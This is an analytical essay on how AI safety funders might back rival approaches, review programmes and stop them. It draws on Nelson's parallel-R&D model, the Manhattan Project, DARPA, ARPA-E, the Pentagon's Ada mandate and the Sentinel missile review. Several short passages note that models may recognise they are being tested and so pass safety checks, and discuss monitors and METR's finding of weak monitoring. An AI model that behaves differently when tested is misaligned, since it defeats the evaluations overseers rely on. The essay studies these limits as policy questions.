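The team announced its decision only about a year and a half after sparse autoencoders became the leading topic in this branch of interpretability. The decision depended on having a baseline that took little compute, because without one the team would have had only its own measure of reconstruction, on which autoencoders kept improving. But researchers had been using linear probes for about a decade, so the existence of a baseline can't explain the timing, and someone still had to decide to compare autoencoders against it.

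The new work was close to the old, which probably mattered just as much because it limited the pivot penalty. Nanda's team at DeepMind could keep its models, much of its software and its knowledge of activations. Unlike a railway changing its gauge, the team also didn't need anyone else to switch with it.

Secure salaries may have helped the team move away from sparse autoencoders. The team says Google gives it a lot of autonomy, and it had no outside grant for the technique to renew. But Kantamneni and Engels presumably had less security, since they did their study as trainees under Nanda. Publishing a negative result did not end Kantamneni's career, and he later joined Anthropic and helped lead its work on natural language autoencoders. However, he had the support of a prominent mentor who had come to the same view. A trainee whose mentor still believed in the technique might have found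 it harder to publish such a result.

Publishing DeepMind's negative results mattered more for other groups' changes of course than for its own. Kantamneni and colleagues had noted a surprising shortage of negative results on sparse autoencoders, which left other groups with mostly favourable evidence. Smith and colleagues reported DeepMind's results in an informal post because they did not think they suited a paper, and LessWrong's moderators promoted the post partly because it reported a failure.

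The delay in making these comparisons looks like a small remediable error. The team now says that in its first six months it learned little about whether autoencoders could make activations understandable, and that practical tasks would have taught it more. It could have run a linear probe at the start for very little money.

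## Funding rival approaches at the same time

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could have compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method at the start, because running both took very few resources. A funder faces the same choice on a larger scale. It can back the approach that looks best, or pay for several and choose between them later.

The economist Richard Nelson studied this choice at RAND, as part of its work for the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which option is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

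### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes a good design if it has one, and otherwise a poor one.

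With $n$ prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is $0.6^n$. The expected cost in millions of dollars and the expected time in months are therefore

$$C = 10n + 50 + 50(0.6)^n, \qquad T = 40 + 30(0.6)^n.$$

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost, $ millions | Expected months | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
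| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype pays for itself even if delay costs nothing, because it often keeps the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype and build another only if the first was poor, up to a limit of three. That would cost $80.4 million on average, less than the cost in any row of the table, but it would take 65.7 months. On these figures, it is the better plan if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer's own calculations favour a mixture, in which a funder runs several trials at once and pays for more only if they all fail. Two rounds were much more profitable than one, and further rounds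 added little.

Both plans depend on a test that separates good designs from poor ones. Pilots can test a fighter by flying it, but an AI safety method may look good because the model recognised that it was being tested. If a funder can't tell which of three approaches works, the money spent on the two extra prototypes is wasted. The first-stage budget should therefore include the cost of a convincing test.

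### Separating uranium for the atomic bomb

The best-known case of parallel development is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A bomb needed either plutonium, which a reactor makes, or uranium with far more uranium-235 than the 0.7% found in nature. Uranium-235 is only about 1% lighter than the common form, and engineers had several ideas for using that difference:

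- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes, and the lighter form gets through slightly faster.
- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms past a magnet, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier form moves outward.
- Thermal diffusion puts uranium between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter form collects near the hot wall.

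In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering the first three methods and the plutonium reactor. They could not identify a front-runner, so they recommended taking all four toward production, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010). James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of those leaders, warned in a letter that by dropping a method "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, 2011).

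The favoured method kept changing. Many scientists at first thought the centrifuge was the most promising, but parts of Westinghouse's model kept failing under heavy vibration, and the leaders cancelled it in November 1942. By then the electromagnetic method was ahead, and one committee considered spending everything on it until Conant talked its members out of it. Within weeks a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first. The leaders approved large plants for both methods and for plutonium, and mostly skipped the usual pilot plants to save time.

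By the spring of 1944 neither method was enriching uranium well enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, proposed thermal diffusion. The project had turned it down in 1943 because a plant that did all the enrichment could not have produced anything before 1946. But the Navy had kept developing it separately, and Oppenheimer realised that it could slightly enrich uranium for the other plants to enrich further. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, approved a plant that June. By the spring of 1945 the uranium was going through all three plants in turn.

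The costs below, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, run to the end of 1945 in the dollars of the time.

| Method | Cost of plant, $ millions | Main decision | Share of uranium-235 after this stage, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | No production plant | Cancelled November 1942 | None |
| Thermal diffusion | 15.7 | Added June 1944 | 0.89% |
| Gaseous diffusion | 512.2 | Approved December 1942 | About 23% |
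| Electromagnetic | 477.6 | Approved December 1942 | About 89% |

The Manhattan Project's three uranium enrichment plants cost about $1 billion, more than half of the project's total spending. The thermal diffusion plant accounted for less than 2% of that $1 billion, and by one estimate it brought the uranium bomb forward by a week. Leslie Groves, who directed the project, later wrote that he would have started work on thermal diffusion much sooner if he had understood what it could do.

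The Manhattan Project is limited evidence for parallel funding. People remember it because it succeeded, and its leaders had wartime money that no charity can match. They also gave up on centrifuges, which proved to be the best method in the long run and later replaced gaseous diffusion. That was still a sensible decision for people who needed a bomb within about three years.

Lenfle instead concludes that the leaders wasted time by treating the methods as competitors. Thermal diffusion was a poor alternative to the other two but a useful first stage for them. AI safeguards can also be combined. A monitor that misses 10% of a model's harmful actions may be inadequate alone, but two such monitors would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. The second would add nothing if both missed the same actions.

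### Approaches that fail together

The same problem affects the whole set of approaches a funder supports at one time. Suppose a funder backs five approaches, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is $0.8^5$, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

Now suppose that all five approaches need the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall. But with $q$ as the chance that the assumption is true and $p$ as each approach's chance if it is, the chance of at least one success among $n$ approaches is

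$$P = q\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

For five approaches this gives 46%. It can never exceed $q$, however many grants the funder makes.

| Number of approaches | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

Three independent approaches do better than five that share an assumption, and four independent approaches do better than any number that share that assumption. The variety of assumptions among the funded approaches therefore matters more than the number of grants.

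This can justify funding an approach that looks weak. If a funder already has four approaches that share the assumption, a fifth of the same kind, with a 20% chance of working, raises the chance that at least one works by 2.6 percentage points. An unrelated approach with only a 5% chance of working would raise it by 2.8 points. A panel that scored the two proposals separately would choose the first. It would have to look at the existing grants to see that the second adds more.

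The Manhattan Project's leaders had this kind of variety in their choice of materials. Scientists understood uranium-235 fairly well but found it extremely hard to separate. Plutonium was easier to separate chemically, but they knew almost nothing about it. A discovery that ruined one route would probably have left the other open. By contrast, gaseous and thermal diffusion used the same corrosive uranium compound, so a problem in handling it could have delayed both.

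Many AI safety methods share assumptions. Some depend on models continuing to write out their reasoning in words, and others on researchers being able to make a model behave in a test as it would in real use. Nearly all the empirical work assumes that dangerous systems will resemble today's large neural networks. That assumption may well be true, and a field can reasonably spend most of its money on methods that depend on it. But funding another such method does little to protect the field if the assumption is false.

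Scherer warns that trials run by one organisation may be less independent than they look, because the organisation tends to favour certain broad approaches. The same probably applies to organisations that share a funder, especially if the same few people assess them.

The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence. A funder can still list the assumptions each grant depends on, then count how many grants would fail if a given assumption were false.

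### When everyone copies the leader

Researchers who begin with different approaches may not keep them. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams that each make a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain method. The value of one decision can depend on several others. In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour or change one of its own decisions, and it keeps the change only if its results improve.

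Copying a more successful team can do harm. Suppose each team makes two yes-or-no decisions. Saying no to both scores 0.6, saying yes to both scores 1.0, and one yes and one no scores 0.3. A team with one of each is one change away from the best answer. If it instead copies a neighbour that scores 0.6, its score doubles, but any single change would then lower it, so the team stops looking.

When Fazelpour and colleagues raised the rate of copying, teams improved faster at first but explored less in the long run. This matches the result of an influential 2007 model by David Lazer and Allan Friedman. The finding is relevant to AI safety because much of the field posts results on the same forums within days, and newcomers can see at once which methods are popular.

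The teams in this model know exactly how good their own results are, and the problem they work on never changes. Real safety researchers are often unsure whether a method works, so they may copy one that is no better than their own. They also share failures, as DeepMind did with its negative results on sparse autoencoders, and this saves others from repeating them. And if powerful AI is only a few years away, faster progress now may be worth some loss of exploration later.

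Thermal diffusion is a useful check on the model, because secrecy both protected it and delayed its use. The Navy went on developing the method after the Manhattan Project had rejected it, partly because the two worked separately. But Oppenheimer could propose using it only after learning of the Navy's new pilot plant and reading its reports. Funders might get some of the benefits of both secrecy and sharing by letting groups work separately until each has a first result, and then requiring them to share it.

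### What AI safety funders have paid for

A funder can invite proposals in many research areas and still fund a narrow range of approaches. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research covered 21 areas, but a funder need not make awards in every area it lists, and grants in two different areas could still depend on the same assumption. Manifund counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million that year from Open Philanthropy's main AI fund, which supports much besides that call. The count isn't broken down by research area or assumption.

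The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since made some very large awards. By November 2026 its database listed 75 grants from the same fund for the year. It gave about as much again to three organisations, through unlisted grants to Resolution and Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

Funding both kinds of work spreads the risk somewhat, because Redwood's methods for controlling AI systems could still be useful if other groups failed to give those systems the right objectives. The Manhattan Project hedged in a somewhat similar way by pursuing both uranium and plutonium. But Redwood's work and the other groups' work both rely heavily on experiments with current models, and the same funder judged both to be promising.

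Coefficient's newest programme for founders, Project Tailwind, is closer to Nelson's plan. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for a new organisation's first stage, up to $20 million for the next, and more than $200 million for the largest. This could let Coefficient try many groups cheaply and expand the ones that do well. Coefficient also publishes a list of projects it wants founders to start, which may help it fill known gaps but could make applications more alike.

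The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools money from philanthropies and AI companies, and its backers also include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Manifund found no published figure for any backer's share. Having many backers makes the fund less dependent on any one donor but doesn't by itself make the research more varied, because pooled money usually goes through one selection process. If the backers had each chosen their own projects, they might have supported a wider range of research but also duplicated more work.

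The British agency ARIA chose a narrower approach with its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to produce mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Few other funders support this idea on a large scale, so the programme adds variety to the field even though the projects within it are similar. ARIA originally planned to have one team lead the development of the machine learning the programme would need. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

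ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and never chose the team, as it explained in an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). Based on the trend across the last four or five leading models, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had come to expect that commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant anyway.

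ARIA moved its effort to the programme's other main part, which develops the mathematical tools. Its *Safeguarded AI* update in 2026 announced a further shift toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Dalrymple handed over the leadership at the same time, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. ARIA reviews applications to the current call for proposals every quarter and expects to fund only a few projects.

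Cancelling the £18 million award was reasonable on Nelson's terms, since a funder gains little by paying for a prototype that somebody else is about to build. But the programme now depends more on AI companies, as most safety research already does. If the companies restricted access to their best models, or if those models proved untrustworthy, ARIA's approach could suffer at the same time as the others. Mathematical proof gives it some protection, because software can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, but the software can't check whether the researchers, or a model helping them, chose the right thing to prove.

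The Survival and Flourishing Fund seeks variety by dividing up grant decisions. About 40 people each control $400,000 to $500,000, which they can use to approve quick grants outside the fund's main rounds. An applicant whom most of them dislike may still find one who is interested. This should produce more varied grants than a single panel would, unless the 40 people all think alike.

A small fund can also protect one neglected idea. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. It received more than 100 applications for its first round and awarded a total of $132,000 to eight of them. The grants averaged $16,500, which makes them a cheap way to try out ideas, though many will be too small to show whether an idea works.

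### When it is better to concentrate

Unlike the second prototype in Nelson's example, a second research approach can make the first one worse, because the two may compete for the same few experienced people. Suppose ten researchers working together have a 30% chance of solving a problem, but a pair working alone has only a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of five independent pairs would succeed is 23%, so the funder should keep the ten together. If each pair had a 10% chance, that figure would be 41%, and the funder should split them up.

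Large experiments, expensive computing and shared software all favour bigger teams. So does the shortage of people who can assess grants, since evaluating one large proposal may take much less work than twenty small ones. The pivot penalty also suggests that researchers' work has less impact when they move to a new topic. A donor who funds a fifth approach by drawing people away from the first four may weaken them all.

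A large organisation can try to get the benefits of both by running several approaches itself. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when teams can learn from one another as they go. Teams in the same building can do this more easily, but having the same employer also makes them more likely to share assumptions.

A short deadline can be a reason to fund several approaches at once rather than concentrate on one. Nelson recommended parallel work because there may be no time to try approaches one after another. But a deadline counts against an approach that can't be ready in time, as it did against the centrifuge. If dangerous AI systems are likely within three years, a theory that needs ten years of work is unlikely to help against them. It could still be valuable if the forecast is wrong, so donors have a reason to keep a few people working on it.

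Los Alamos kept a second approach in reserve while it designed the bomb. Most of its effort went into a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium or uranium into another, but a small group studied implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. In July 1944 the laboratory concluded that the gun would never work with plutonium. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, which was possible because the small group had already made important discoveries and he had the authority to reassign everyone. An AI safety donor could fund a similar reserve but could not reassign researchers in other organisations.

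### AI agents and the cost of a trial

AI research agents could change this calculation by making trials cheaper. If a prototype in Nelson's example cost $2 million instead of $10 million, and each month of delay still cost $1 million, the best number of prototypes to build at once would rise from three to six. Agents could also ease the shortage of researchers, since a funder could test a neglected method without persuading an expert to leave a popular one.

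The saving will be largest where a clear score is enough to judge the result. It will be smaller in much of safety research, where somebody still has to decide whether the experiment measured the right thing. So a funder with fifty cheap trials may need to hire more people to check them.

AI agents could also make approaches more alike. In simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, an AI system that gave every team the same advice helped only when teams relied on it moderately and the problem divided neatly into parts. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar answers. Choosing at random among several good suggestions helped only with problems that divided neatly. Advice that accounted for each team's other decisions worked in a wider range of cases.

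A funder could support rival approaches at the same time by giving each group of AI agents a different starting assumption and telling the group to keep to it even when another group is ahead. If fifty trials all started from the idea that the same model produces most often, they would mostly test one approach.

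## Rules for stopping programmes and changing who decides

A funder that backs several approaches still has to decide when to stop funding each one. People tend to put this off because whoever chose the approach would have to admit a mistake, and the researchers who depend on the money would lose it. Some institutions force the decision with rules that set a date or cost limit at which somebody must choose again, or that replace the person who chooses.

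### Fixed terms at DARPA

DARPA, the military agency whose contests spread benchmarks through AI research, typically employs its programme managers for less than five years (DARPA, *Program Managers*). A former manager, writing for the Computing Community Consortium (2021), recalled that every manager's badge carries an expiry date and that nobody serves more than six years.

DARPA's programmes end too. *Our Research*, an archived DARPA page from 2016, describes about 100 managers running roughly 250 programmes, which last three to five years on average. At an average of four years, more than 60 would end each year.

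DARPA programmes end unless somebody starts a successor, whereas programmes at most funders continue until somebody cancels them. By the time a DARPA programme ends, its original manager has often left, so a new manager can drop the approach without admitting a mistake of their own. Gerbi (2023), in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, argues that fixed terms also make staff more candid, because managers who can't build a career at the agency aren't competing for promotion and can criticise one another's plans openly. Gerbi writes as an insider, having helped run ARPA-E, an energy research agency that copied DARPA's fixed terms.

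There is little direct evidence that fixed terms work. DARPA has a long record of successes, but its budget of about $3.5 billion a year and a military that may buy the results could also explain them. Separating the effect of the terms would require comparing similar offices with and without them. The history of benchmarks also suggests that a fixed term can end an agency's funding for a practice without ending its use elsewhere. Judging AI by benchmark scores outlasted DARPA's managers because researchers outside the agency had taken it up.

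### Early terminations at ARPA-E

Staff at ARPA-E, part of the US Department of Energy, agree technical milestones with each research team and check progress against them. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that isn't progressing.

Most public funders make a grant and then leave it alone, but ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget or timeline. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal records to study these decisions. They found that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

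They also compared projects that ended up a similar size. Projects that staff had cut, for example from three years to two, were less likely to produce research outputs in the short term than projects planned at the shorter length from the start. This is what one would expect if staff were cutting the weaker projects.

But cutting a project could also disrupt it. A team that expects three years may spend the first two building equipment, and then have nothing to publish when the money stops. Nobody knows what the shortened projects would have produced with their full time and budget, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show whether the savings went to better research, or whether any of the abandoned projects would have succeeded ten years later. Goldstein and Kearney establish that ARPA-E's staff act on bad news, which many funders fail to do. They don't establish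 their broader conclusion that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research more productive.

Even ARPA-E's successes are hard to count. According to Physics Today, when researchers studied how its start-ups had fared, the agency objected that the researchers had left out companies that grew from university research it had sponsored.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this way of running an agency suits research that has a practical mission, concerns an early-stage technology and takes place where the existing innovation system works poorly. AI safety fits that description fairly well, but it is difficult to write milestones that a method can't pass just because the model detects that it is being tested.

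### When a leading scientist dies

Changing who decides should matter most where established researchers keep others out. The best evidence on this comes from the life sciences. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. The timing of these deaths had little to do with how well the fields' ideas were doing, so the comparison works somewhat like an experiment.

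After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more than expected from the comparison. These additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, but they suggest that the subfields had been missing good work.

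Few of the stars seem to have blocked rivals directly by controlling journals or grants. Outsiders appear to have been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own subfield. After a star died, outsiders were also less likely to enter if the subfield was close-knit or the star's collaborators held influential positions in publishing and funding. Replacing one person may therefore change little if that person's allies still review papers and grant applications.

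That last finding is the most relevant to AI safety, where researchers, mentors and grantmakers often know one another well. But a grantmaker whose fixed term ends can still do research and give advice, so fixed terms would remove less of an incumbent's influence and knowledge than a death does.

### How the Pentagon stopped requiring Ada

An institution can also keep an early choice in place by making it compulsory. From the 1980s the US Department of Defense required its programmers to use Ada, a programming language it had commissioned.

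The department had good reason to want a common language. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review by the US National Research Council, cites an estimate that military software in the 1970s used at least 450 languages and dialects. Programmers could not easily move between projects, and often only the company that wrote a system could maintain it. The department's computing costs rose by 51% between 1968 and 1973, although hardware was getting much cheaper.

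No existing language met the requirements for computers built into weapons, so the department designed a new one, Ada, and released it in 1980. Contractors were slow to adopt it. The early compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, were slow, unreliable and expensive. In 1983 the department required Ada for new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the requirement to most of its other software. A project manager who wanted to use another language had to get a waiver from a senior official.

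Outside the military, increasing returns favoured other languages. C and C++ had cheaper tools and more programmers, and makers of commercial software usually supported them first. In 1996 the Council's committee looked through job advertisements in two newspapers and found that Ada made up less than 3% of the mentions of languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23%. Only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught Ada. The department had hoped its backing would make Ada popular everywhere, but the commercial market had grown far larger than the military one.

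Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense in charge of the policy, asked the Council for a review. Its committee found that many projects had ignored the rule. Officials had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, even though they approved most requests. Yet in 1994, 33% of mission-critical software written in languages of Ada's generation was in Ada and 22% was in C, which the department had never approved. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who had not sought a waiver.

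Other managers used Ada where it didn't suit the job, because they feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them. As a result, officials couldn't tell from the number of waiver requests where the requirement was failing.

The committee wanted to keep the requirement for weapons and other combat systems, where it thought Ada gave better software at lower cost over a system's life. Commercial products were plentiful for payroll, logistics and similar work, so it wanted the requirement dropped there. It also told the department to either spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and users or give up the requirement entirely. At the time, the department was planning to cut that support to almost nothing.

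The committee based this advice on thin evidence. It admitted that the data on programming languages could not settle the matter alone, and it relied partly on anecdotes and expert judgment. Its members included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products, which is a reason to be wary of its case for keeping Ada in weapons but makes its advice to drop Ada elsewhere more persuasive.

*Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), a memo of 29 April, went further than the committee by ending the requirement for all software and abolishing the waivers. Project managers would choose a language on engineering grounds, with Ada as one option. An email attributed to Paige described the requirement as the "lone contentious point of resentment" in the department's software policy. Harbaugh (1997) posted the email to a forum, in *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be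 proud)*, but could not vouch for it. The next year, the department announced that it was closing the office that had promoted Ada (Route Fifty, *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*, 1998).

One memo was enough because nobody had to convert existing programs. The department had about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons systems and no cheap way to translate them, but it could leave those programs in Ada while new projects chose their own language. The review also went to an official who wanted it and could act on it, as with the 1954 missile committee.

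The delay looks like a remediable error. The requirement had no end date, and officials could have found out well before 1996 that projects were ignoring it. It is much harder to judge whether Paige was right to drop it for weapons too, because the department didn't collect data that would show whether its weapons software got better or worse.

### How the Sentinel missile survived its review

Paige could have left the Ada policy alone. For expensive weapons, Congress has made review compulsory through the Nunn-McCurdy Act. A programme is in critical breach if its cost per unit rises at least 25% above the current baseline. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* then requires the Secretary of Defense to terminate it unless he certifies five things to Congress:

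1. The programme is essential to national security.
2. No alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably at less cost.
3. The Pentagon's cost assessment director considers the new cost estimates reasonable.
4. The programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its managers are able to control the cost from now on.

In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach in Sentinel, the intercontinental missile due to replace the Minuteman III. The Department of Defense (2024) put the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81% more than it had estimated in 2020. Most of the increase came from the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them, not the missile. That July, the department certified all five points and kept the programme. As the law requires, it also withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure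 the programme.

William LaPlante, the official who made the decision, described the alternatives in the Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* (2024). A team led by the Pentagon's cost office had compared four or five, including keeping the Minuteman III until 2070 and mixtures of fixed and mobile launchers. He said each cost too much, failed to meet the military's requirements, or both. He gave no details, so outsiders can't check how close any of them came to being acceptable.

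Under the law, reviewers judge alternatives against the existing requirement. If that requirement specified the current number of missiles, an option with fewer would fail, no matter how much money it saved. John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman, objected in the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* that the reviewers had not asked whether the United States needs a land-based force of the present size. The law does make the department estimate what the programme would cost with reasonable changes to its requirements, and the version it certified has smaller and simpler launch facilities. But reviewers can make such changes without asking whether the whole programme is still worthwhile, much as the Air Force might have made Atlas's warhead smaller in 1954 without rethinking how accurate the missile had to be.

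The department was also reviewing its own earlier decision. LaPlante conceded that when it approved full development in 2020, it did not know enough about the ground facilities to estimate their cost well. American utilities made a similar mistake when they ordered dozens of light water reactors before any full-scale plant had run.

In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to build new silos for its Sentinel missiles instead of reusing the old ones. It now plans 450 of them and may have to buy land for 120, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026). The 2024 review therefore compared the alternatives with a version of Sentinel that the Air Force is no longer building.

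Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026) also reports that Congress's auditors warned the Minuteman III may have to stay in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The Air Force may therefore pay for part of an alternative that the department rejected. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 5 December 2026) reported that a new approval for full development was close but had not yet come. The Air Force aims to have the first Sentinel missiles in service in the early 2030s.

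The details of the comparison are secret, so Sentinel may still be the best choice. The law did make the department admit the cost, withdraw its approval and redesign the launch facilities. But the threat of automatic termination is weak when the department that wants the programme can prevent termination by signing a certificate. Paige's review of Ada carried no such threat but led to a much larger change, because the person in charge was willing to make one.

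### What AI safety has

AI safety funders use weaker or less regular versions of these practices.

| Practice | Example elsewhere | Nearest equivalent in AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for those who choose | DARPA | Changeable panels at the Survival and Flourishing Fund; a new director for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme |
| Stopping work early | ARPA-E | ARIA's cancellation of an £18 million award before choosing a winner |
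| Outside review of a whole policy or agenda | Ada | Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research |
| A threshold that triggers termination | Sentinel | None known |

Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI is the best precedent. Before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to assess several of MIRI's papers on agent foundations. It published anonymous reviews, along with its own strong reservations about the research. Outside praise later helped persuade it to make a larger grant in 2017, so it did respond to reviewers. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and the timing, and no rule required it to repeat the review or to review agendas it liked better.

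Outsiders have occasionally reviewed a funder's record. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), the independent researcher Nuño Sempere used public information to judge how that fund's early grants had turned out. He published a summary but not his verdicts on individual recipients, which protected them from embarrassment but made his judgments hard to check. Manifund and others can use public grant databases to add up who paid for what, but not to tell whether the research was any good.

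Fixed terms are rare for the people who make funding decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can change its evaluators from one round to the next. Britain partly modelled ARIA on DARPA, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed directors in 2026. Coefficient Giving is not known to limit how long its grantmakers serve, and it has good reason not to, because it has trouble hiring them.

Most grants end after a year or a few years, so funders must decide whether to renew them. The people who decide are usually the ones who made the original grant, and they consider one organisation at a time. Five organisations that share a doubtful assumption could each get a renewal for competent work without anyone reviewing the assumption. No large AI safety funder seems to have published in advance what result would lead it to stop supporting an agenda. Researchers can set such a condition for themselves,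 as Google DeepMind's interpretability team in effect did when it compared its favourite technique with a simple baseline.

The field has made more progress in reviewing companies. On 20 October 2026, the testing non-profit METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring looked weaker than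 the published evidence had suggested.

METR reviewed a claim about particular models at a particular time. Reviewers of a research agenda would judge whether it is still worth funding compared with the alternatives. A company could pass a review like METR's with methods that will soon stop working, and a promising agenda could not yet be making any released model safer. Funders who used such reviews to check their own choices would learn little about the approaches that no company uses.

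METR's findings are still useful to funders. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, then much of the work on alignment training and safeguards has not yet been tested under the conditions it is meant for. A funder could ask the researchers it supports in those areas what they expect to happen as the models become more capable.

### What frequent review costs

Every change of decision-maker loses some knowledge. DARPA warns in its archive that the people who ran a finished programme have usually moved on and may not be available to answer questions. A successor may then repeat an experiment that failed ten years earlier, or abandon a method for a reason the previous manager had already found to be mistaken. *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* raises the related problem of how an agency keeps a long effort going when its managers change every few years.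 Good written records help, but grantmakers also rely on impressions of people that they would hesitate to write down. AI safety has so few experienced grantmakers that replacing them on a schedule would be difficult.

Reviewing old grants also takes time that evaluators could spend on new proposals, which may be the ones that add variety. Researchers who expect a review every year have a reason to choose problems that will give them something to report by then.

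Stopping rules most disadvantage research that is slow to produce results. Acting on poor performance, as ARPA-E's staff do, is sensible if early results predict later ones. But early results can mislead, as they did with neural networks, which took a long time to do well on benchmarks.

Frequent reviews end bad approaches sooner, but they also make it more likely that a good one is ended by mistake. Suppose a good approach needs ten years to produce anything, and each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending it. With a review every year, its chance of surviving all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. With a review every three years, it faces only three, and its chance rises to $0.9^3$, or 73%. If each review also has a 50% chance of ending a bad approach, a bad approach lasts two reviews on average, which is two years with annual reviews and six years with reviews every three years.

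| Schedule | Chance that a slow but good approach survives | Average time before a bad approach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, 10% wrongly stopped | 35% | 2 years |
| Every three years, 10% wrongly stopped | 73% | 6 years |
| Every year, 3% wrongly stopped | 74% | 2 years |

In the last row, reviewers are less likely to stop good work by mistake but just as likely to catch bad work. The slow approach does as well as it would with a review every three years, and the funder still drops bad approaches after two years on average. A funder that can improve its reviews that much gains more than it would by changing how often it holds them. One way to improve them is to agree at the start what a slow project should be able to show after one year.
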